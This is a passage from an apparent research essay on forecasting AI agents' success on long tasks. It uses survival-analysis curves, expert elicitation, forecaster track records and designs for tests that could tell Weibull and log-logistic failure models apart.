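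The generalised gamma distribution has three parameters and contains the constant-hazard and Weibull curves. It approaches the log-normal, which is closely related to the log-logistic, but does not contain the log-logistic itself. The generalised F distribution has a fourth parameter and contains all of these, including the log-logistic. Jackson, Sharples and Thompson (2010), in *Survival Models in Health Economic Evaluations*, applied flexible curves of this kind to a decision about screening for oral cancer.

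For agents there is a family with a more direct interpretation. Start with Zhao's formula, in which a task's chance of success is e^(−Z·(t/s)^k) and Z is higher for harder tasks. Let Z vary between tasks of the same length according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v. Averaging over tasks, and setting the scale s so that the curve passes through 50% at t = h, gives

S(t) = (1 + (2^v − 1) · (t/h)^k)^(−1/v)

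When v = 1, the formula gives the log-logistic curve with slope k. As v approaches zero, tasks of equal length become equally hard and the formula becomes the Weibull curve, or the constant-hazard curve if k = 1.

The next table shows four members of this family for the 10-hour agent, with k chosen so that they all have the same slope at ten hours.

| v | k | 99% horizon | Success on a 1,000-hour task | Two runs of a 10-hour task both succeed |
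|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Weibull) | 0.60 | 31 seconds | 0.002% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.2 minutes | 0.7% | 30% |
| 1 (log-logistic) | 0.83 | 2.4 minutes | 2.1% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 6.6 minutes | 4.5% | 38% |

Between 5 and 20 hours, these four curves stay within two percentage points of each other, so ordinary success rates contain little information about v, and forecasters have to rely on their priors for the rest. A forecaster who thinks v is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 gives the agent a 0.35% chance on a 1,000-hour task, while one who thinks it is equally likely to be 1 or 2 gives it 3.3%. They disagree in the same way as two people who weight the Weibull and log-logistic curves differently, except that their disagreement is about how much tasks differ.

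That is still some progress, because people may have better grounds for an opinion about tasks than about which curve is right. Repeated runs also provide evidence about v, as the last column shows, if the runs are independent. But the gamma distribution is another assumption, and a different distribution of difficulty could fit the same repeated runs and have different tails.

*Blended Survival Curves* (Che, Green and Baio, 2022) makes the role of assumptions more visible. It mixes a flexible curve fitted to the observed period with a second curve that encodes beliefs about long-term survival. A forecaster could similarly use Nguyen and Fithian's spline for tasks of up to 30 hours and state a separate assumption for longer ones.

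### Scenarios when one kind of error costs more

Health economists usually choose one curve and then test others. Pennington's *Survival Analysis*, a one-page summary of Latimer's guidance, recommends choosing the most appropriate model and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives. In their aneurysm study, Jackson and colleagues wanted averaging to supplement these repeated analyses rather than replace them, because the separate results show which beliefs the decision depends on.

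Suppose a company is deciding whether staff should check the 10-hour agent's work on two-minute jobs. A check costs £1 and catches every failure, and each failure that gets through costs £100. Without checks, the expected loss per job is £0.23 under constant hazard, £0.86 under the log-logistic model and £2.24 under the Weibull. The equal-weight average is £1.11, so checking is just worthwhile.

If the company cares only about its expected costs, the average already accounts for a failure costing more than a check. The separate figures show how much the answer depends on the weight given to each curve. If the other two curves share the remaining weight equally, checking lowers expected costs only when the Weibull curve's weight exceeds 27%. The company can then debate whether the Weibull curve deserves more than that, without agreeing on an exact weight.

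Scenarios matter more when losses don't rise in proportion to the number of failures. Suppose the company could absorb 15 failures in 1,000 jobs but would lose its main client after 20. The averaged forecast of 11 failures looks safe, but the Weibull forecast is 22. Unless the company has good reason to rule out the Weibull curve, it should keep checking, at least until its own records show a lower failure rate.

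The cautious choice of curve depends on the decision. The Weibull is the worst case for someone relying on agents to do short jobs, while the log-logistic is the worst case for someone worried about what agents might accomplish on long projects. Say a government wants safeguards in place before agents can complete one in ten harmful projects of 1,000 hours. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach that level about three months later on the log-logistic curve, six on the Weibull and ten under constant hazard.

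The average of those dates is between six and seven months away, so a six-month programme would appear to finish in time. But if the log-logistic curve is correct, it would finish three months late. If being late is much worse than being early, the government should have temporary safeguards ready by February 2027 and use the extra time to improve them if a later date proves correct.

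## Expert judgement as a source of prior weights

Two forecasters can accept the same test results and still disagree about what agents will do, because they began with different views of the failure curve. Bayes' theorem relates those starting views, or priors, to the final ones:

final odds = starting odds × (marginal likelihood of one curve / marginal likelihood of the other)

When two curves fit about equally well, the ratio in brackets is close to one, so the final odds are close to the starting odds. In the earlier example, counting each task once left the log-logistic curve 1.25 BIC points ahead of the Weibull, which gives a ratio of 1.9. A forecaster who starts by giving the Weibull curve a 30% probability ends at 19%, and one who starts at 70% ends at 56%. For the 10-hour agent, the first forecaster then estimates a 1.7% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task, and the second estimates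 0.9%.

If the data can't determine the weights, a forecaster can ask people who know the field to estimate them. Doing this with a structured procedure is called expert elicitation.

### What to ask

A forecaster could ask an expert why agents fail, what a curve's parameters are, or how often an agent will succeed at a particular kind of job.

Ord's slight preference for the Weibull curve is a judgement about why agents fail. Such judgements don't determine the curve, since Hilton's chain of steps and Zhao's mixture of constant hazards both lead to a log-logistic curve. Someone could be certain that agents fail one step at a time and still not know which curve to use.

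Questions about parameters are precise but hard to answer. Cooney and White (2023), in *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, note that some early engineering methods required experts to judge the mean and variance of the Weibull shape parameter, which is much harder than judging something observable. Few people who use agents every day could say whether κ is 0.60 or 0.77, although the 10-hour agent would fail 15 of every 1,000 one-minute tasks at the first value and 5 at the second.

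It is better to ask experts directly for those failure counts. The question means the same thing whichever curve the expert believes in, and anyone can check the answer once the agent has done the tasks. Counts also make small probabilities easier to think about. Che and colleagues suggest expressing a 20% chance of surviving ten years as 20 patients in 100. They then turn the answer into artificial data, with 80 of the 100 dying at random times before year ten, and fit a curve to it in the usual way.

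However, an expert who expects 15 failures may be counting five that broken tools or faulty scoring would cause on a task of any length. Allowing for those five with a 99.5% reliability ceiling raises the implied κ from 0.60 to 0.66, so it helps to ask experts why they expect failures as well as how many.

### From expected failures to a curve

Let F be the share of tasks of length t that the expert expects the agent to fail. Rearranging the two curves gives

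- Weibull: κ = ln(log₂(1/(1 − F))) / ln(t/h)
- Log-logistic: β = ln(F/(1 − F)) / ln(t/h)

For one-minute tasks and a 10-hour horizon, t/h is 1/600, and its natural logarithm is −6.40. If an expert expects 15 failures in 1,000, F is 0.015. Then log₂(1/0.985) is 0.0218, its natural logarithm is −3.83, and κ is 3.83/6.40, or 0.60. The table gives κ for other answers and extends each curve to 100-hour tasks.

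| Failures in 1,000 one-minute tasks | Weibull κ | Weibull: successes in 100 100-hour tasks | Log-logistic β | Log-logistic: successes in 100 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.65 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.83 | 13 |
| 1 | 1.02 | fewer than 1 | 1.08 | 8 |

Every answer about one-minute tasks matches one curve from each family, so a single answer isn't enough to distinguish the families. An expert who expects five failures could have in mind either a Weibull curve with κ = 0.77 or a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83.

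A question about 100-hour tasks separates the log-logistic curve from the Weibull. If the same expert expects 13 successes in 100, the log-logistic matches both answers, and if they expect two, the Weibull does. An answer of eight matches neither, but it matches a curve in the wider family from the previous section, with v = 0.5 and k = 0.80.

To turn the answers into weights, the analyst also needs to know how sure the expert is. An expert might guess eight successes in 100, with a 95% chance that the true figure is within a factor of four. The analyst can represent this belief as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and weight each failure curve by the height of the bell curve at its prediction. The log-logistic curve then gets 90% of the weight and the Weibull 10%. If the best guess is four instead of eight, the log-logistic curve's share falls to 35%. Few experts could justify choosing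 eight over four, so weights obtained this way are fragile.

These conversions also assume that the expert accepts the 10-hour horizon. If they think it is five hours, 15 failures imply a κ of 0.67, not 0.60. A third question, about 10-hour tasks, would reveal whether they accept the horizon.

### Procedures for asking several experts

Jeremy Oakley and Tony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, to guide a group of experts to a single probability distribution. It works roughly as follows:

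1. A facilitator circulates a summary of the evidence and defines exactly what the experts are to estimate.
2. Each expert, working alone, gives the highest and lowest plausible values, and only then a central estimate. This order makes it less likely that the expert will set the limits too close to a favourite number.
3. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them all to the group.
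4. The experts discuss why they differ.
5. They agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion.

The Delphi method replaces a group meeting with rounds of anonymous answers and feedback. Researchers have used it for several kinds of AI forecast, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert gives a median and a 90% interval for every question, including test questions whose true answers only the analyst knows. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer fall below the interval, nine between its lower end and the median, nine between the median and its upper end, and one above it. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert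 would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with exactly those counts scores 1. Counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, in the same order, score about 0.1, and counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 score about 0.0001.

Cooke multiplies each expert's calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow intervals, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving wide ones. Experts below a chosen level of calibration get no weight. For a question about agents, the test questions might be the pass rates of existing agents on tasks that the experts haven't seen.

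Without a meeting, an analyst has to combine the experts' answers by formula. A linear pool averages their probabilities. A logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean and rescales it so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose one expert expects the 10-hour agent to fail one in 1,000 one-minute tasks and another expects it to fail 15 in 1,000. With equal weights, the linear pool gives eight failures per 1,000, which implies a κ of 0.70, and the logarithmic pool gives 3.9, which implies a κ of 0.81.

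Cooney and White compare linear and logarithmic pooling of whole distributions, using two experts whose average estimates of a constant hazard are 0.8 and 2.0. The linear pool has two peaks and a 95% interval from 0.40 to 2.79, while the logarithmic pool has one peak and an interval from 0.77 to 2.22. Unlike linear pooling, logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the analyst adds new data before or after combining the experts. But it gives zero probability to anything that one expert considers impossible. A single expert who ruled out the Weibull curve would remove it permanently, so linear pooling is safer for weighting curves.

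### What expert opinion changed in survival models

Cope, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, followed the Sheffield framework to collect expert opinion on survival with tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment. The trial of children and young adults had reported only a year and a half of results. The researchers asked experts what share of patients would be alive after two, three, four and five years, and to give limits they were 99% sure contained the true figure. A web application displayed the answers as the experts entered them and asked the experts whether they were certain.

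Cooney and White later combined the opinions about years four and five with longer follow-up from the same trial. Their method multiplies the likelihood of the data by a penalty for disagreeing with the experts:

exp(−½ · ((S(t) − μ)/σ)²)

Here S(t) is the survival that a curve predicts at time t, μ is an expert's estimate of it and σ is the expert's uncertainty. The estimate has more influence on the curve when the expert is confident, meaning σ is small, and less when there are more patient data. The penalty depends only on predicted survival, so it works with almost any curve. Cooney and White's free software, expertsurv, supports eight types of curve, including constant-hazard, Weibull and log-logistic.

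They compared the curves by the deviance information criterion, which resembles BIC in that lower scores are better.

| Curve | Trial data only | With expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 277.1 | 274.4 |
| Log-logistic | 277.7 | 273.8 |
| Weibull | 279.2 | 275.4 |

The constant-hazard curve ranked first of the eight curves on the trial data alone. Adding expert opinion moved the log-logistic into first place, because the experts thought high long-term survival quite likely, which favours curves with a falling hazard. But it barely changed the gap between the log-logistic and Weibull curves, which was 1.5 points without expert opinion and 1.6 with it. All eight curves stayed within three points of each other because the pooled opinion was vague, with a 95% interval for four-year survival from 28% to 70%. Expert opinion did narrow the range of survival that each curve predicted.

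The experts' pooled forecasts for years two and three overlapped with the survival observed in the later follow-up more than their individual forecasts did. In simulations where the fitted curve had the right form, adding an expert's opinion generally improved the extrapolation if the expert was within 25% of the true survival rate. Experts on AI agents may well be further off than that. After five failures on one-minute tasks, the two curves' predictions for 100-hour tasks differ almost eightfold.

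### How well AI forecasters have done

In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and nearer events such as AI benchmark scores. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier, mostly geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

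| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, though they overestimated it in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a formula that extended the current trend.

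The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since mid-2025. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* explains that this score came from only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved just two that none of the previous leading models had solved.

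The spring 2026 survey asked about METR's 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If the 50% horizon of about 40 hours reported in November is right, the three curves from the 10-hour example give an 80% horizon of between 6 and 13 hours. The median expert did not expect the 80% horizon to reach 8 hours until 2030.

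In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts as a LEAP panellist. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. His forecast of six hours for the 80% horizon was more accurate. Todd blames his misses partly on placing forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

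The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The 80% horizon advanced at 66% of the pace on the scenario's published graph, but that graph contained an error. The horizon advanced at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasting model behind the graph. By November 2026 the project's forecasts were too cautious. Even its most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up AI progress as much as Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates.

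This record is a good reason to distrust slow growth trends and to pool forecasts. Pooling also captures uncertainty that a single adviser's forecast would miss. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. But the record has little evidence about failure curves. Almost every question was about how good AI would be by some date, and none was about how often an agent would fail one-minute tasks.

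### Shared sources

Experts on agents have mostly read the same things, especially METR's chart. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) call METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring, partly because METR had changed its task suite and measured new agents. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon also started from METR's trend. In March she raised it to more than 100 hours, which now looks too high.

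If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 20 experts provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. Analysts also risk counting METR's data twice. If an expert gives the Weibull curve 30%, then lowers this to 19% after reading METR's results, an analyst who treats 19% as a prior and applies the same results again gets 11%. Analysts can avoid this by asking what weight the expert would give the curve without those results, though few people can separate that judgement from what they have since read.

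Forecasters can also look for evidence that doesn't come from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. These forecasts are useful checks on the growth trend but have no obvious bearing on the failure curve.

AI systems could serve as extra experts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on unusual ones. They are cheap enough to run on hundreds of test questions, which would suit Cooke's method. But adding more of them doesn't necessarily help. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters was not significantly different in performance from ten professionals, while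 a team of all 274 did much worse.

### Judging what nobody has seen

The doctors in the leukaemia study had treated similar patients, but hardly anyone has watched an agent attempt hundreds of 100-hour tasks under controlled conditions. Experts' answers about such tasks are therefore guesses based on shorter tasks. A good record on near-term questions may not help much either. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it could not be used to decide whose views to trust. Cooke's test questions have the same weakness if they only superficially resemble the questions being forecast.

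Experts know more about short tasks, because companies give agents thousands of them. But those tasks may differ from METR's. Naam put the 80% horizon on Google's work at about nine minutes. On a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83, an agent with that horizon fails 39 of 1,000 one-minute tasks. If a Google engineer truthfully reported 39 failures and an analyst put that number into the 10-hour conversion, κ would be 0.45, lower than any value Hamilton gave for leading agents. The question therefore has to specify which tasks it covers, preferably with examples.

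Wording can cause other errors. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because one question asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A question about the number of failures is less likely to cause confusion.

Equal weights are also a prior, and nobody has defended them, so they are no safer than an expert's weights. For the expert who expected five failures on short tasks, expecting eight successes in 100 on long tasks puts 90% of the weight on the log-logistic curve and gives the agent a 1.9% chance of completing a 1,000-hour task. Expecting four successes puts 35% of the weight on that curve and gives a 0.8% chance. Equal weights give 1.1%. The expert's answers don't settle the forecast, but the expert can give reasons for them that other people can question.

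## Which future data would tell the models apart

New measurements are most useful where the gap between the models' predictions is large compared with chance variation and each result is cheap to obtain. Five-hour tasks are fairly cheap, but they're a poor choice for the 10-hour agent from earlier sections, because the log-logistic and Weibull curves differ by less than a percentage point at that length.

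The table shows what four accounts of failure predict for that agent. In the first two, all tasks of the same length are equally hard. The other two share the log-logistic curve with β = 0.83 but explain it differently.

| Measurement | Constant hazard | Hazard falls during a task (Weibull, κ = 0.6) | Constant hazard, but tasks differ | Each task always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on one-minute tasks | 0.12% | 1.5% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
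| Success on 30-hour tasks | 12.5% | 26% | 29% | 29% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| Two runs of a 10-hour task give the same result | 50% | 50% | 72% | 100% |
| Second half of a task, compared with the first | Equally risky | Less risky | Equally risky | No prediction |
| κ fitted with exact human times | 1 | 0.6 | Below 1 | Below 1 |

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an analyst wants to reject the log-logistic curve if the Weibull curve is right. Let p₀ and p₁ be the failure rates that the log-logistic and Weibull curves predict at some task length. The number of tasks needed is about

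n = ((1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The 1.96 limits the risk of rejecting a correct log-logistic curve to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of rejecting the log-logistic curve if the Weibull is right. For one-minute tasks, p₀ is 0.00487 and p₁ is 0.0148. The top of the fraction is 0.238 and the bottom is 0.00995, so n is 23.9², or about 570.

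| Task length | Agent's 50% horizon | Log-logistic and Weibull predictions | Tasks needed | Expert time to time each task once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 hours | 0.49% and 1.5% fail | 570 | 10 hours |
| 10 minutes | 10 hours | 3.2% and 5.8% fail | 450 | 75 hours |
| 30 hours | 10 hours | 29% and 26% succeed | 2,700 | 80,000 hours |
| 100 hours | 10 hours | 13% and 6% succeed | 175 | 17,500 hours |
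| 10 hours | 1 hour | 13% and 6% succeed | 175 | 1,750 hours |

These figures assume that the analyst already knows the horizon and both curves' slopes, that the tasks are independent, that scoring is perfect, and that one expert completes each task on the first try. Real tests would need more than these figures indicate. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't substitute for adding new ones, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome.

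### Short tasks and faulty scoring

The one-minute test depends on only a handful of failures. Among 570 tasks, the log-logistic curve predicts about three failures and the Weibull curve about eight. Seven or more failures would reject the log-logistic curve. The test's power is 74% by exact calculation, slightly below the 80% given by the formula.

Now suppose that 1% of the tasks are broken, so that no agent can pass them. A log-logistic agent's failure rate becomes

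0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0049 = 1.5%

which is exactly what the Weibull curve predicts with no broken tasks. The test would then reject a correct log-logistic curve about three times in four. Even one broken task among the 570 raises the risk of a wrong rejection from about 2% to 6%.

Eight failures are few enough to inspect by hand. Whoever inspects them should decide whether each task was broken before learning how the total compares with either prediction. Wrong answers marked as correct are harder to find among more than 500 passes, but they matter less. If the scorer passes 1% of wrong answers, it hides only 1% of the failures, which is too few to affect the comparison.

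A test on ten-minute tasks is less fragile because failures are more common. The curves are 2.6 percentage points apart at that length and one point apart at one minute. But ten minutes is in the middle of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where difficulty hardly rises with human time, so both curves' predictions may be wrong there. Testing both lengths would be better than testing either alone, and would also help detect a reliability ceiling. A ceiling adds about the same number of failures at every short length, while both curves predict more failures on ten-minute tasks than on one-minute ones.

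METR adds that very short tasks are hard to design and to time reliably. But timing errors matter less here than scoring errors, because the "one-minute" tasks would have to take almost four minutes before a log-logistic agent failed as often as the Weibull curve predicts at one minute.

Telling the curves apart at much lower failure rates takes much larger samples. Hamilton estimated that at rates around 0.01%, this would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent ones. His example gives the same rate for both curves, presumably by mistake, but the estimate is reasonable. Distinguishing a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.05% takes between 9,000 and 17,000 tasks, depending on which rate is the null hypothesis. Nobody will write that many tasks by hand and keep the share of broken ones far below 0.01%.

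### Long tasks

On 100-hour tasks, the log-logistic curve predicts twice as many successes as the Weibull, and a few broken tasks would change that gap little. Collecting this data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. At about $300 an hour, 17,500 hours would cost over $5 million.

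Testing with 30-hour tasks would take more than four times as much expert time as testing with 100-hour tasks, because the models' curves are so close at that length. Tasks longer than 100 hours wouldn't save expert time either. At 200 hours each, 104 tasks would be enough, but timing them would take 21,000 hours.

Testing a weaker agent would require much less expert time. Both curves depend only on the ratio of a task's length to the agent's horizon, so testing an agent with a one-hour horizon on ten-hour tasks gives the same comparison with a tenth as much expert time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 59-minute horizon, would be a good candidate. This approach assumes that weak and strong agents have failure curves of the same shape. Hamilton found no clear trend in κ, but his estimates were noisy.

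*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite rose from 14 to 31. Partly as a result, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Even a few long tasks therefore help measure horizons, but 31 are far too few to choose between the curves. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks.

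A low success rate on 100-hour tasks could mean that the Weibull curve is right or that difficulty rises faster beyond 30 hours. Running agents with different horizons on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations. A change in how difficulty grows should affect every agent at the same task length, whereas the Weibull curve's faster decline should appear at the same multiple of each agent's horizon.

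The tasks also have to be hard to divide into shorter, independent ones. Cotra argues that many projects of several person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each, and that managers can divide them among a team. If a 100-hour project consists of ten separate parts, and the agent can check and retry each one, it may do better than any of the curves predict. That result would be important, but it would be little evidence about failure on a single 100-hour task. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion to measure difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would give such projects shorter times.

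### Better human times

Timing errors are the main threat to the long-task test. If tasks labelled as 100 hours really take 61, an agent that follows the Weibull model completes 13% of them, the same rate the log-logistic model predicts for 100-hour tasks.

An error of that size is quite likely. Barry's analysis for METR models the recorded time as the true time multiplied by a random factor. The natural logarithm of this factor has a standard deviation of 1.05 for estimated times and 0.78/√m for tasks that m people completed while being timed. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of METR's 228 tasks have an expert's estimate rather than a usable measured time.

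Choosing tasks because their recorded times are long also selects tasks whose recorded times are too high. Such errors would partly cancel out if analysts chose tasks at random. Suppose the true lengths of the candidate tasks centre on 30 hours, with about two-thirds between 11 and 82 hours. Tasks estimated at 100 hours would then typically take 53 hours. Tasks recorded at 100 hours would typically take 63 hours if the figure came from one timed attempt, and 85 hours if it came from four.

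Noise also flattens the failure curve. Imagine an agent with a constant hazard, so that κ is 1, and true times that scatter around the recorded ones by the amounts in Barry's model. Fitting a Weibull curve through its success rates at recorded times of 5 and 20 hours gives the following values:

| How each task got its human time | κ that the analyst would find |
|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 0.72 |
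| One timed attempt | 0.82 |
| Four timed attempts | 0.94 |

Timing noise alone could produce much of the range of κ that Hamilton gives for leading agents, 0.6 to 0.9. If κ moved close to 1 as METR timed more people, the constant-hazard curve would be a serious contender again. Timing noise would no longer be a plausible explanation for a κ below 1 if the value stayed near 0.6.

Barry tried to estimate the effect of the noise without new timings, using a method called simulation-extrapolation. He added more noise to the human times, creating 200 versions of the data at each noise level, and refitted the curve to each version. He then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. The results suggest that leading agents' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, with a plausible range from no change to 60% shorter. Their 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer, with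 a plausible range from no change to 50% longer.

These ranges are wide because the method is unstable. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range for the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ran from no change to a 150% increase. As a simpler check, he capped all human times at eight hours, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

Zhao also points out that the correction suits recorded times that scatter around the true ones, as when different people take different amounts of time on the same task. If an expert gives similar-looking tasks the same value, the true times might scatter around the recorded ones instead. Adding noise would then produce the same pattern, but the correction would go too far.

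More timed human attempts would reduce the noise. In the 1.1 suite, 26 of the 31 long tasks have only estimated times. If these tasks take 12 hours on average, two successful attempts at each would take about 620 hours. More timings would also narrow the intervals around horizons. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times makes these intervals 14% wider. METR should record failed attempts and publish each person's skill level, so that others can check whether differences in skill bias the growth trend.

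### Repeated runs on different days

Repeating runs on existing tasks requires no new human completion times. Zhao showed that, under certain assumptions, we can infer k, the shape of the hazard within a task, from agreement between runs.

If the 10-hour agent attempts each ten-hour task twice, the log-logistic curve implies that the two runs will give the same result 72% of the time under a constant hazard (k = 1) and 86% of the time under a steadily rising one (k = 2). By the sample-size formula, about 75 tasks would be enough to distinguish these two cases. Distinguishing a constant hazard from a slightly falling one (k = 0.83) would take nearly 600, so repeated runs can detect a strongly rising hazard with far fewer tasks than a slightly falling one.

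Starting the runs on different days keeps temporary shared technical faults from distorting the estimate of k. With a constant hazard, a correlation of 0.1 from such faults would make k look like 1.1, and one of 0.49 would make it look like 2. Separate days don't help with faults that persist, such as a broken task.

METR currently launches six runs per task, and staff often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. METR should set the number of runs in advance and apply the same restart rules to every task. In one of Zhao's examples, a task's chance of entering the analysis equals the agent's chance of failing it, and a constant hazard then gives an estimated 1/k of 1.14 instead of 1. If the chance of entering equals the agent's chance of success, the estimate is 1.73. Both errors would look like evidence of a falling hazard.

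Even perfect data on repeated runs wouldn't distinguish the log-logistic curve from the Weibull. If every task has a constant hazard and the tasks differ in difficulty, two runs of a ten-hour task have the same outcome 72% of the time under the log-logistic curve and 70% under the Weibull.

### The same task at several lengths

Researchers need to follow an agent through a task to see how the risk of failure changes along the way. They could build 20-hour tasks with hidden tests at one, five, ten and 20 hours, and record where each run goes wrong. One person's attempt would provide human times for all four lengths, so timing these nested tasks would take no more work than timing ordinary ones.

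The comparison has to be within each task. If researchers pooled the tasks, a constant risk would appear to fall, because most runs that reach the midpoint are on easy tasks.

Starting some runs at the midpoint, with correct work already in place, would avoid this selection. It would also distinguish between the two explanations for a k above 1. If the later parts of a task are inherently harder, new agents that start at the midpoint will also fail more often there. If the agent's own mistakes build up, only agents that started at the beginning will fail more often.

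Researchers could insert a known error at the midpoint of some runs, as Serval did with a simple counter. In one version the error would be only in the files, and in another it would also be in the agent's record of its earlier work. If agents fix only the first kind, they can recover from mistakes but tend to trust their own history. Zhao recommends combining nested tasks with inserted errors. None of the other designs here directly measures the hazard within a task.

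Checkpoints are difficult to use in practice because an agent may do the work in a different order from the person whose attempt set them, or fail a test at five hours and fix the problem by ten. Researchers would need to count an error as a failure only if the agent never corrects it. They would also have to hide the tests, since an agent that saw a failed test would know where to look for the error.

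*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gives an example of this kind of record from a much simpler setting. Agents played a game modelled on the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or two if they wait. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the game, or keep waiting for a larger one. Across 84,540 games with eight AI systems, 17.6% ended early, including 6.2% at the first step. After the first step, the average risk of ending early was therefore below 1% per step.

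Bogdanov and colleagues recorded the step at which each game ended, so they could estimate the hazard at every step. The early drop in the pooled figures doesn't mean that any system became more patient, because the least patient systems may have left the game first. Giving in to temptation is also very different from making a mistake in a software project. But the method of recording when each failure happens, for each system and condition, carries over to work on long tasks.

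### Records from real work

Companies have far more data on agents than any test suite provides. Over 100,000 one-minute jobs, the log-logistic curve predicts about 490 failures and the Weibull about 1,480, a gap much larger than the chance variation of a few dozen. Researchers have started to use such records. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to an exploratory analysis that used transcripts to estimate how much time coding agents save.

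However, users don't report every failure. If they report only a third of them, the Weibull agent appears to fail about 490 times, the same as the log-logistic one. Users may also retry a job until it works or correct the agent halfway through, and the records may count both as successes.

People also choose which jobs to give an agent, and more data doesn't correct for that. In the earlier example, easy and hard tasks were equally common and had half-lives of 40 and four hours. If users assign one-hour jobs at random but select 20-hour jobs so that nine in ten are easy, the agent's success rate on 20-hour jobs is 64% instead of 37%. A Weibull curve through the success rates at one and 20 hours then has a κ of 0.53, instead of 0.79 under random assignment. The company would conclude that its agents handle long jobs much better than they actually do.

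A random sample of a few hundred jobs would give a fairer picture than an archive of 100,000 jobs that users selected. The company could draw the sample before anyone has judged whether the jobs suit an agent, estimate how long each would take a person, let the agent finish without help, and have someone check every result. Some jobs are too risky to assign this way, so the sample would still leave out part of the company's work.

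### Which horizons would count against each growth trend

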